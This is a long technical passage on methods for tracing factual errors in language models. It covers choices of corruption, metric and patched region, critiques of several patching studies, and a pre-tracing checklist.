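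Lu and colleagues had a language model generate lists of name parts, removed unsuitable ones by hand, froze the lists, and combined the parts using fixed random seeds. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found no match for 2,995 of the 3,000 prompts. The other five all involved superhero names, such as "Captain Lara". These results make stored facts unlikely but do not rule them out, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is "Emily Brown", a name that many real people share.

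Answers about invented subjects are simpler to label because any specific answer, even a hedged one, counts as a hallucination, and anything else counts as a refusal. A second language model applied this rule and agreed with human labels on all 200 answers checked. It agreed on only 83% of 120 answers about real subjects, where it also had to decide whether each answer was correct.

The results also show how much an error set depends on the model and the relation. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 34% of the questions, while the instruction-tuned version refused 80%. In all four main models, hallucinations were more common for relations where a single linear formula can approximately convert the model's representation of a subject into that of its object. Comparing invented subjects from one relation with real subjects from another would therefore mix the effect of missing knowledge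 with the effect of the relation.

Invented subjects work best as a comparison group, with the same relations and templates as the real errors. They cannot replace real errors in a trace because questions about them have no correct answer, and without one a researcher cannot measure whether an intervention restores it. The model's answer may also rest on a shortcut, as when GPT-2 XL predicted Japanese citizenship for the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi.

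### Checklist before tracing

1. **One correct answer.** Remove subjects with several valid objects, and list accepted aliases and broader answers, such as a country where the record gives a city. For facts that change, such as a chief executive, fix a date.
2. **Tokenisation.** Split every correct and wrong answer with the model's own tokenizer. Exclude pairs that share a first token, or score the whole answer. For Llama 2, Saynova and colleagues accepted a token only if it had more than three characters and matched the start of the recorded answer.
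3. **Answer format.** Let the model write several words without restrictions and check that they answer the question. Record the rank of the scored token among all tokens, so that an answer in fortieth place is not mistaken for the model's first choice.
4. **Refusals.** Give refusals and hedged answers their own labels, and state whether the prompt allowed the model to decline.
5. **Label audit.** Have people check a random sample from each group and relation against an outside source, without seeing the traces. If they find no mistakes in 200 labels, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.
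6. **Frozen prompt list.** Before the first trace, save the exact prompts, accepted answers, sampled outputs, labels and reasons for exclusion, along with the model version. Keep all wordings of a fact together when dividing the list into pilot and test sets.

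## Tracing a wrong answer

Even a carefully checked set of errors can't be used directly in the three-run procedure, because restoring activations from the intact prompt only restores the error. If the model places the Space Needle in "Portland", the trace can show which sites support that answer, but not what would have produced "Seattle".

To test a correction, a researcher needs a second run in which the same model does better on the same fact. The researcher can add random noise to the subject until the right answer becomes more likely, or find a run that is correct without noise by sampling the same prompt repeatedly or rewording it.

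### Noise that happens to correct the model

Yu and colleagues used noise. They measured an error by comparing the probability of the wrong answer o′ with that of the right answer o on the prompt u:

y = log [ p(o′ | u) / p(o | u) ]

A positive y means the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. The two answers are equally likely at y = 0, and with natural logarithms, the wrong one is ten times as likely at y = 2.3. The published method has three runs.

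1. Wrong run. Run the model on the intact prompt, save the MLP and attention outputs, and record y.
2. Corrected run. Add Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings and record the new value, y′. Keep the noise draw only if y′ is below 1.
3. Patched run. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one activation with its value from the wrong run. Record y″.

The paper defines the indirect effect as y″ − y and averages it over prompts and noise draws.

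This definition does not fit the third step. Suppose y is 6 and the noise lowers it to 0.5. The formula gives −5.5 if the patched site has no influence and y″ stays at 0.5, and 0 if the site alone restores the whole error and y″ returns to 6. The natural measure for this patch is y″ − y′, which gives 0 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. The text after the formula describes the opposite patch, in which an activation from the corrected run replaces one in the wrong run and should lower y. The effect would then be y − y″. The paper's heat maps show positive effects, so they probably come from one of these two measures, but it isn't clear which.

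The main text and the appendix also describe the noise differently.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Where the noise goes | The subject's tokens | The first token of the subject |
| Standard deviation | Three times that of the input embeddings | 1 |
| Draws kept | Those with y′ below 1 | Ten that lower y |

Neither rule guarantees a corrected run. The right answer is more likely than the wrong one only when y′ is below 0, but a limit of 1 allows the wrong answer to be up to 2.7 times as likely. Under the appendix's rule, any decrease in y counts. About 71% of draws met that rule, and they lowered y from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. At 11.7 the wrong answer is about 120,000 times as likely as the right one, and at 2.3 it is still ten times as likely.

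### What a correcting draw represents

Noise on the subject makes it harder for the model to identify what the prompt is about, which can lower y without improving the model's recall of the fact. In an invented example, the probability of "Portland" falls from 60% to 2%, and that of "Seattle" rises from 0.1% to 1%. This lowers y from 6.4 to 0.7, so the draw passes even the stricter rule. But "Portland" is still twice as likely as "Seattle", and the model's answer may now be a third city.

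In a case like this, the third step is close to an ordinary causal trace with the wrong answer in place of the right one. It finds sites that carry the subject information that leads the model to answer "Portland". It doesn't show that those sites have malfunctioned, because a site that works normally and passes on a mistaken association from an earlier layer would have the same effect.

Keeping only the favourable draws adds a selection problem, because for almost any answer, some random draws will favour it. A simple control is to repeat the selection with an unrelated answer of the same type. If the noise favours "Denver" over "Portland" as often as it favours "Seattle" over "Portland", then a correcting draw is not evidence that the model has stored the right city. Yu and colleagues report no such control.

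Random changes to a model's hidden states can produce right answers. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes patches that take hidden states from a model's written reasoning about maths problems and recover the correct final answer. Of the successful patches, 20.7% still worked when random vectors of the same norm replaced the hidden states. Maths problems are not factual recall, but this result shows why a success rate needs a random baseline.

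### The 1% rule

Before averaging the traces, Yu and colleagues divided the errors into two types. They used the logit lens to find the true object's rank in each layer's MLP output at the last subject token. They classed an error as an extraction error if the true object ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, and as an enrichment error otherwise. The cut-off was rank 320 for Llama-2 and 502 for Pythia and GPT-J.

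| Model | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (chat version) | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it has less general knowledge than newer models. The accuracy results offer little support for this, since GPT-J did slightly better on its prompts than Pythia did on its own. Alternatively, the logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs, which would also lower the rank of true objects.

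The best argument for the cut-off is that the vast majority of correct answers pass it. A rank outside the top 1% is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but this doesn't show that 1% is a better limit than 0.5% or 2%. The true object can also pass by chance, because it only has to reach the top 1% in one layer. If its rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would do so at least once in about 27% of cases. Ranks in real models are not independent across layers, and common words such as country names may rank highly for any subject, so the actual rate of accidental passes is unknown. A study can estimate this rate by ranking objects that belong to other subjects, such as "Boston" for the Space Needle, and then choose a cut-off that separates them from true objects.

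Word order can also affect the result. The rule is meant to show what the model has retrieved about the subject before it processes the relation. This works for "Asprey's headquarters are in", where the subject comes first. But in "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is", the relation comes first, so the vector at the end of the name can already reflect it. The same fact might therefore count as an enrichment error with one template and an extraction error with another.

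The right answer can rank low even when the model has learned the fact. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that Llama-2 7B got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when asked directly, it replied that the answer was not clear. They applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt. At the best layer for each relation, the right answer ranked first in an average of 78% of successful recalls but only 31% of failed ones.

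Jiang and colleagues' results also depended on the lens. Wrong answers became visible only in the last two layers with the logit lens, but before layer 20 of 32 with the tuned lens, which uses a separately trained translation for each layer. A division based on ranks is more convincing if it holds for both lenses. Checking knowledge by repeated sampling, which *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also describes, requires neither lens.

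### Where the noise method located the errors

Yu and colleagues traced MLP outputs at the last subject token and attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. Most of the large effects were in lower-layer MLPs for enrichment errors and in upper-layer attention for extraction errors. The paper does not narrow these regions down to particular layers.

The effects were small compared with the change the noise produced. The heat map scales go up to about 1.5, while the noise lowered y by 9.4 on average. If both figures describe the same errors, no single output accounts for much more than a sixth of the change.

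The trace also could not have shown a role for MLPs at the end of the prompt, because it did not include them. Jiang and colleagues found that in failed recalls, these MLPs lowered the right answer's score and raised the wrong one's in the last layers. They projected each output onto the vocabulary and, in a separate test, set outputs to zero, but they did not patch between runs. Their result is a good reason to include these MLPs in the next trace, though it doesn't refute this one.

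Yu and colleagues checked whether the two types were just a product of the 1% rule by comparing three-model averages of features that do not depend on that rule.

| Feature | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association of the subject with the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of the subject with the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise draws that leave the wrong answer preferred | 86% | 45% |
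| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 |

The association between a subject and an answer is the inner product of their input embeddings. Subjects of extraction errors have stronger associations with both answers, which fits the idea that the model has learned more about these subjects.

Enrichment errors are more robust to noise, which makes the model prefer the right answer in about 14% of draws, compared with 55% for extraction errors. Finding ten such draws therefore takes about 70 attempts for an enrichment error and 18 for an extraction error. If the study kept only these draws, its traces of enrichment errors come from much more unusual noise than its traces of extraction errors.

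The paper's entropy figures contradict its claim that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors. Entropy is slightly higher for extraction errors, and higher entropy means less certainty.

### Patching between two wordings

A correct run is easier to interpret when it occurs without noise. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) patched between a wording that succeeds and one that fails. They trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on invented facts written as "The capital of X is Y". The trained model completed "The capital of X is" correctly for nearly every fact they tested, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly.

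They took the vector at the last token of the failing prompt and replaced it with one from a successful prompt.

| Replacement vector at layer 4 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| From the successful wording, same fact | 96.3% |
| From the successful wording, different fact | 95.1% |

A random vector of the same norm recovered nothing, and neither did a patch at the country's name. Patching the vector from the failing wording into the successful one reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

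The most informative result came from patching in a vector from another country's prompt. The model named the capital of the country in its own prompt, but it would have named the other country's capital if the vector had carried the answer. The patch therefore allowed the model to retrieve the fact and did not supply the answer. Anyone who patches a correct run into a wrong one needs this control to distinguish these two effects.

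Some of the effect arose because the two wordings end in different tokens, "is" and a colon. A patch at layer 0 is equivalent to swapping one token for the other. At layer 4, a vector from a prompt without a country still produced 73.4% correct answers, so most of the effect there came from the final token. By layer 6, vectors from prompts without a country recovered only 2%, while vectors from prompts with a country recovered 70% to 78%. Comparing two wordings that end in the same token would avoid the problem.

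These failures occur when a prompt asks about a fact taught by fine-tuning in wording absent from that training. Errors in an ordinary pretrained model may be less clear-cut. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reverse patch reduced accuracy only to 55%.

### Patching between two samples of one prompt

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt removes differences in prompt wording. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. A prompt qualified if at least two completions were correct and at least two were wrong, judged by matching words in the text. Of the 27 prompts that qualified, only four were ordinary factual prompts, all about capital cities. Most of the others contained a false premise or referred to something invented.

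For example, the model continued a prompt about the capital of Myanmar with "Naypyidaw" in some runs and "Yangon" in others. Akarlar saved the activations from both kinds of run, then replaced the residual-stream vector at the first generated token in one run with the vector from a run of the other kind and let the model continue. The experiment covered all 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, with eight prompts tested three times each, for 24 trials per layer.

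| Patch | Result | Rate | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run into wrong run, layer 24 | Corrected | 33.3% | 17.9–53.3% | 24 |
| Correct run of an unrelated prompt into wrong run | Corrected | 12.5% | 5.9–24.7% | 48 |
| Another wrong run of the same prompt into wrong run | Corrected | 12.5% | 4.3–31.0% | 24 |
| No patch, new sample | Correct | 10.4% | 4.5–22.2% | 48 |
| Wrong run into correct run, layer 20 | Made wrong | 87.5% | 69.0–95.7% | 24 |

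Akarlar interprets the gap between 33.3% and 87.5% as evidence that wrong answers are easy to induce and hard to correct. The matched patch did better than no patch (p = 0.025), but the comparison with an unrelated correct patch was inconclusive (p = 0.056). Neither test corrects for choosing the best of 28 layers, and Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory. The intervals are also too narrow if repeated trials on the same prompt tend to give the same result.

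The location is the weakest part of the result, because neither peak is good evidence that its layer differs from the others. The average correction rate across all layers was 16.0%. If every layer had that rate and the trials were independent, the best of the 28 layers would reach 33.3% or more about 55% of the time. For corruption, where the average was 68.5%, the same calculation gives a 58% chance of a peak at least as high as the one observed.

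The paper also gives different rates for the same condition. For a correction at layer 20 and the first generated token, the rate is 20.8% in the sweep over layers, 29.2% in the sweep over steps, 12.5% in the test of longer patches and 33.3% in the comparison with controls. If these are separate runs, they show how much a rate based on 24 trials can vary. The differences also weaken the claim that correction requires a sustained intervention, which rests on a rise from 12.5% after patching one step to 33.3% after patching four. In the comparison with controls, patching a single step already gave 33.3%. The corruption rate at the same layer and step also varies, from 87.5% in the layer sweep to 58.3% in the test of longer patches.

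The difference between the two directions is too large to be sampling noise, but disruption alone might explain it. Every control patch went into a wrong run, so the corruption rate has no control. When Akarlar resampled the prompts without a patch, about 90% of the answers were wrong or unclassifiable, so a patch that merely disrupted a correct run might lead to a wrong answer most of the time. Patching a wrong state from an unrelated prompt into correct runs would test this.

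The comparison with the 10.4% baseline also depends heavily on which eight prompts went into the experiment. Over all 27 prompts that qualified, 32% of the original samples were correct, almost the same as the best correction rate.

The patch also comes too late to explain the original error. The two runs are identical until the model samples its first token, which at random begins one city's name or the other. The patch acts after the model has written that token, so the experiment measures whether the model can return to the right answer after a wrong start. Akarlar acknowledges that it does not measure what causes the runs to separate.

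### Supplying the right and wrong answers

In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) created the two runs by adding the right answer to the prompt in one and a wrong answer in the other. The 300 prompts concern medicine, finance and transport. One describes a medical emergency in the United States and ends with "Dial:", followed by "911" in one run and "999" in the other. Marín patched the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the right token's logit recovered. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

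The three models gave very different results. Average recovery was close to 0 throughout LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 for prompts that required a specific fact, with a standard deviation of 0.96. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1.0 at every depth and 1.38 for one group of prompts. For the first two models, Marín concludes only that patching one layer at a time did not locate the mechanism, which could be spread across many components or be in one place that the method misses. The paper excludes StableLM-2 because recovery at the first layer seemed impossible, and attributes the result to a mismatch between layer numbers in the code.

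However, if the runs differ only in their last token, a valid patch should produce full recovery at every layer. Earlier positions can't depend on later tokens, so they are identical in both runs. Once the patch replaces the vector at the last position, the rest of the computation matches the right-answer run. At the first layer, the patch changes "999" into "911". The results near zero for LLaMA-2 and Mistral are therefore the ones that need explaining. Recovery from the first layer is expected for StableLM-2, but its result is suspicious because it exceeds 1 and varies between prompts.

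The method requires single-token answers, but the examples in the appendix include answers of one or two full sentences. If the experiment used these, the runs would differ at many positions, and patching only the last position might have little effect. The near-zero results may reflect the experimental setup more than how the models process the answers.

The argument provides a way to check patching code. If two prompts differ only in their last token, patching the full residual stream at that position should give a recovery of 1 at every layer, apart from rounding error.

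Even a valid version of this experiment would not trace an error that the model makes on its own, because the researcher supplies the wrong answer. After "999", the model predicts the text that follows the number rather than the number to dial. Marín leaves open whether the low score for "911" reflects a rejection of the wrong answer or only the influence of the token already there. Adding an unrelated token in a third run would help separate these explanations.

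### Answers that follow or ignore a text

Another approach traces each answer without a corrected run, then compares groups of answers. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) did this with Fakepedia, a dataset of paragraphs that present false facts, such as Nintendo developing iOS 8. They grouped answers by whether they followed the paragraph or ignored it.

One method replaces each token of the subject with a special non-text token in the corrupted run. It then restores one kind of output at one token position in all layers together, and divides the recovered probability by the total probability lost. This needs 48 times fewer runs than layer-by-layer tracing in GPT-2 XL and 32 times fewer in Llama-2 7B, but it can't show which layer matters.

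The MLPs at the last subject token had larger effects when the model ignored the text, and no component stood out when it followed the text. In this dataset, following the text means giving a false answer, so the strong MLP effect seems to indicate recall from memory, not error. A classifier given the traces of GPT-2 XL distinguished the two groups with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 76.3% when given only the probabilities from the clean and corrupted runs. The traces therefore contain information beyond the model's confidence, although a difference between groups does not show that changing the MLPs would change the answer.

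### What each comparison can establish

The same large effect at a site supports different conclusions depending on how the researcher obtained the two runs.

| Comparison | What a large effect supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intact subject and noisy subject | The site carries information that favours the wrong answer over the right one | Whether the site failed, and whether the noisy run recalled the fact |
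| Two wordings of one fact | The site affects whether the model can retrieve a fact it has learned | Whether the same site matters for facts that the model gets wrong in every wording |
| Two samples of one prompt | The site affects how the model continues after its first token | Why that token was likely in the first place |
| Two supplied answers | The site carries the difference between the two answers | How the model produces such an error by itself |
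| Separate traces of two groups | The groups depend on the site to different degrees | Whether changing the site would turn one kind of answer into the other |

When rewording a prompt removes an error, patching between the two wordings is the most informative option. It uses a real correct run, works in both directions and does not depend on random sampling. Patching in a vector from a different fact shows whether the original patch transfers the answer or helps the model retrieve it.

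Researchers can apply noise to a wider range of errors, including those that persist in every wording. But there is least reason to believe that the model has a right answer to recover when the error is this persistent.

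## Choosing the corruption, the measure and the patched region

Two studies can trace the same answer in the same model and find different sites because they corrupt the prompt differently, score the answer differently, or patch more or less of the model at a time. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from tracing correct answers, but tracing an error requires the same choices.

### Size and shape of the noise

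Meng and colleagues tried four corruptions in GPT-2 XL besides their standard Gaussian noise of 3σ (three standard deviations of the token embeddings).

| Corruption | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ | Total effect too small to make out indirect effects |
| Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ | Smaller effects than the standard noise, but large enough for a trace |
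| Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings | Smaller effects than the standard noise, but large enough for a trace |
| Standard noise on the subject and on the token after it | Somewhat smaller effects, with the last subject token still prominent |

The effect might peak at the last subject token only because it is the last corrupted position. The last test addressed this by extending the noise to the next token, and the peak did not move.

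The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. Noise that matches the covariance of real embeddings has about the same total variance as Gaussian noise of size σ, yet it did enough damage for a trace. It may do more damage because it disturbs the directions in which real embeddings differ, but it also shifts each embedding by the mean, which may contribute.

The location of the peak therefore seems fairly robust once the noise is strong enough, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still give the right answer with noise just slightly below the standard level. A noise level chosen for one model also doesn't carry over to another. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX, while Arora's tutorial uses about 0.135 for GPT-2 XL. A study should check on every prompt that the noise changes the output.

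### Noise or swapped words

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can replace the subject with another, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "Kinkakuji Temple" in a prompt about the landmark's city. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring groups of five MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.

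With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, close to the peak Meng and colleagues had reported. With swapped subjects, that peak hardly stood out, whether measured by probability or logit difference. Across several group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from running GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". Three of the model's attention heads copy the name they attend to. On intact sentences, an average of 58% of their attention went to "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads kept the same pattern but attended to "John" instead. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention,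 with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John".

Other heads direct this attention. Restoring their values fully recovered the answer after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but recovery was only about half after noise (0.49). Some of the damage from the noise evidently reached the copying heads without passing through these other heads.

The layer-16 peak may still be real, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim otherwise. Noise also doesn't always produce the clearer peaks. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping numbers produced peaks up to four times as high as adding noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, and noise where no suitable word of the same length exists.

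A trace that uses a swap can only find sites that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", changing the landmark to the Louvre reveals sites that handle the landmark, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" reveals sites that determine which attribute the model recalls. The second comparison is better for errors where the model may have recalled the right subject but answered a different question about it.

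The choice of which words to corrupt matters just as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of method and measure missed at least two of the three copying heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every combination found all three, but no combination found the heads that steer them, so either experiment alone would have given a misleading list of heads.

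Swapping subjects also can't supply the correct answer when the model gets it wrong. Suppose the model places the Space Needle in Portland and Kinkakuji Temple in Kyoto. Patching between these prompts shows where the model distinguishes the two subjects, but neither run outputs "Seattle". To look for a correction, the researcher still needs another wording or sample in which the model places the Space Needle in Seattle.

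Either kind of corruption allows patching in both directions, restoring clean activations to test whether a site is sufficient or inserting corrupted ones to test whether it is necessary. In Heimersheim and Nanda's experience, inserting corrupted activations tends to be the more sensitive test. Prompts that differ in only one respect help with both tests, because restoration then has less to repair and corruption destroys less.

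### Probability, logit difference and log ratio

The probability of an answer depends on the logits of all the words in the vocabulary, while the logit difference compares only two logits, as in logit(Seattle) − logit(Portland). The log ratio that Yu and colleagues used for errors, log [p(wrong) / p(right)], is the same measure with the sign reversed, because the two probabilities share a denominator, which cancels out.

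The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two patches. In the invented example below, the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a logit of 0 and "Portland" a logit of 3, and the rest of the vocabulary has the same combined weight as a single token with a logit of 3. Patch A raises the "Seattle" logit by 2, and patch B lowers the "Portland" logit by 3.

| | Corrupted run | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
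| Probability of "Seattle" | 2.4% | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| Probability of "Portland" | 48.8% | 42.2% | 4.5% |
| Logit difference | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Gain in probability of "Seattle" | – | 13.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Gain in logit difference | – | 2 | 3 |

By probability, patch A is about six times as effective as patch B. By logit difference, patch B is better, although it only lowers the logit of the competing answer and does not raise that of "Seattle". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference. They advise also checking the two answers separately.

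Probability has a different weakness, which is that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. An average over probabilities therefore mostly reflects the prompts on which a small change in the logit changes the probability a lot. Components add to logits, so the logit difference is closer to what each component contributes.

Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the "John and Mary" task. After a swap, the right name had a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the drop of about 2.7 points that Zhang and Nanda required for detection. The logit difference detected both heads.

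This limitation is serious for tracing errors. When the model answers wrongly, the right answer often has almost no probability, so measuring probability can't reveal a site that suppresses that answer.

The measure also affects which token position looks important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every token position in GPT-2 XL, then divided the summed effect at the last subject token by the summed effect at the middle subject tokens.

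| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption, the last subject token had the larger total effect when measured by probability but the smaller one when measured by logit difference. That token's special role in factual recall therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

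Ranks and accuracy are poor guides when searching for sites. They miss a large contribution that doesn't quite change the top answer, and they can attribute the whole effect to a small contribution that does. They are more useful at the end of a study, for checking whether an intervention corrects the answer. Calculating extra measures takes almost no computation once the model has run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Studies of errors should also report the log-probability of each answer.

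### Normalised recovery

Park and Jo reported normalised recovery, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, because noise damaged their models to widely varying degrees, which made raw gains hard to compare. This measure works well as long as the total effect is large. The invented figures below show what happens when one fact out of ten barely responds to the noise.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Recovery |
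|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine facts | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Tenth fact | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 600% |

The patch recovers 25% for nine of the ten facts, but the mean recovery is 82.5%. The median is 25%, and dividing the average gain by the average total effect gives 27%. If the noise had slightly raised the tenth fact's probability instead of lowering it, its total effect would have been negative and its recovery could have been a large negative number. Probability differences this small can also come from low numerical precision.

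Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran into this problem when they traced how Qwen 32B estimates a figure from four conflicting sources. Some prompts had total effects close to zero, which led to extreme recovery values in the marketing scenario. To reduce the influence of these values, they winsorised their curves, replacing values below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles.

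Winsorising keeps a few prompts from dominating the average, but their ratios, which mean little, still contribute to it. It also changes the top and bottom 5% whether or not their denominators are small. It is better to set a minimum total effect in advance, report how many prompts fall below it, and give the median and the unnormalised effect alongside the mean.

Any measure that divides by a small number carries this risk. Zhang and Nanda examined a measure that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had used to study arithmetic, which includes the gain in probability divided by the corrupted probability. After the numbers were swapped, the right answer's corrupted probability was usually tiny. The measure peaked extremely sharply, mostly because dividing by this probability magnified the differences between layers.

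Small denominators are especially likely to distort scores in error studies that accept any noise draw that lowers the preference for the wrong answer. If a draw lowers the log ratio from 6.0 to 5.9, the denominator is 0.1, so a patch that changes the ratio by 0.3 would score 300%.

### One layer or a window

Restoring a single MLP output usually has little effect, so many studies restore a window of neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLPs in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of restoring each MLP alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original experiment, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

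They suggest two reasons. Restoring several layers stops corrupted information from building up between them, and the layers may together perform a computation that no single layer can. In either case, the effect can be attributed only to the window as a whole. Patching single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

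A window also makes the location less precise. If only layer 17 mattered, a ten-layer window covering l−4 to l+5 would show the same effect at every plotted layer l from 12 to 21. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 36% of the 28-layer GPT-J, so a comparison between models should use windows that cover similar shares of the depth.

Patching a whole attention layer can also hide heads that matter. If one head adds 1 to the logit difference and another in the same layer subtracts 1, patching the layer shows no overall effect. Heimersheim and Nanda advise moving from large regions to small ones, which saves time, but researchers should still test individual heads in at least a sample of the layers that show no effect.

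The choice of boundaries between patched regions can also produce misleading results. One of the four sources in Pradhan and Goley's experiment is an analyst who supports an estimate with a description of methods and some statistics. They traced these two parts as separate regions. In one version of the message, the supporting text was a single phrase of jargon, so the boundary split the phrase. Restoring one half moved the answer away from the clean result, while restoring the other moved it back. Pradhan and Goley attribute these opposite effects to the arbitrary split. Each region should contain whole names or phrases, with its boundaries located using the model's own tokenizer.

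### Sites that hide one another

Testing one site at a time can miss a pair of sites that work only together, or a pair in which each site can replace the other. Testing both at once reveals either kind of pair.

Compensation causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and head B is normally inactive. When the researcher disables A, B becomes active and adds 1.4, the 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

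| Disabled heads | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0 |
| A and B | 2.0 |

The separate effects add up to 0.6, less than a third of the joint effect. Comparing the sum with the joint effect is therefore a useful check for hidden sites. Patching a window of layers measures the joint effect only for adjacent layers, but redundant components may be far apart or at different token positions.

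Testing every combination of components is impossible because GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which form 719,400 pairs and about 10²⁴ sets of ten. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster search for the set of heads and MLP neurons that together most affect a chosen measure, such as accuracy or fairness. The search uses soft interventions, which can vary in strength instead of being on or off, so an optimiser can choose the set by solving a continuous problem. Constraints then turn the result back into a yes-or-no decision about including each component.

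Yan and colleagues report that the method efficiently finds sets with a large effect on the measure and outperforms existing approaches. The search suits errors with no single strong site. It also needs stricter controls than a heat map, because an optimiser choosing among so many sets can find one that happens to work on the search prompts. A fair comparison tests the chosen set on new prompts against random sets of the same size.

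### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch without running them one by one. It uses the gradient, which describes how much the measure would change if an activation changed slightly, and multiplies it by the change that the patch would make:

estimated effect = (a_new − a_old) · ∂M/∂a

Here a_old is the activation in the run that receives the patch, a_new is its replacement, and M is the measure. The gradient ∂M/∂a comes from the same run, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results.

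For each pair of prompts, the method needs two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all sites at once. Exact patching needs a separate run for every site. A seven-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has about 2.2 million sites if each MLP neuron counts separately. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion sites.

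The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which the method misses important sites because this assumption is false.

- **Saturated attention.** Suppose that a head chooses between two tokens and gives one of them 99.8% of its attention. The gradient there is almost flat. If the patch moves the underlying score from 6 to −2, the attention really falls by 88 percentage points, but the straight-line estimate is a fall of 2.
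- **Cancellation.** Suppose that a site raises the measure by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.05. If the method overestimates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated net effect is only 0.0025.

The improved version recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less computation than two runs. To reduce cancellation, it also repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which takes one backward pass per layer.

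Exact patching of the highest-ranked sites shows which of them the method has overestimated, but it can't reveal sites the method has missed. For those, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining sites and use the results to calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

They tested heads and neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and doubt that the approximation holds as well for whole layers or windows, because patching them makes a larger change. Related gradient methods have given mixed results. Meng and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave scattered maps that did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLPs. Park and Jo multiplied activations by gradients and found the same early site as in their causal traces.

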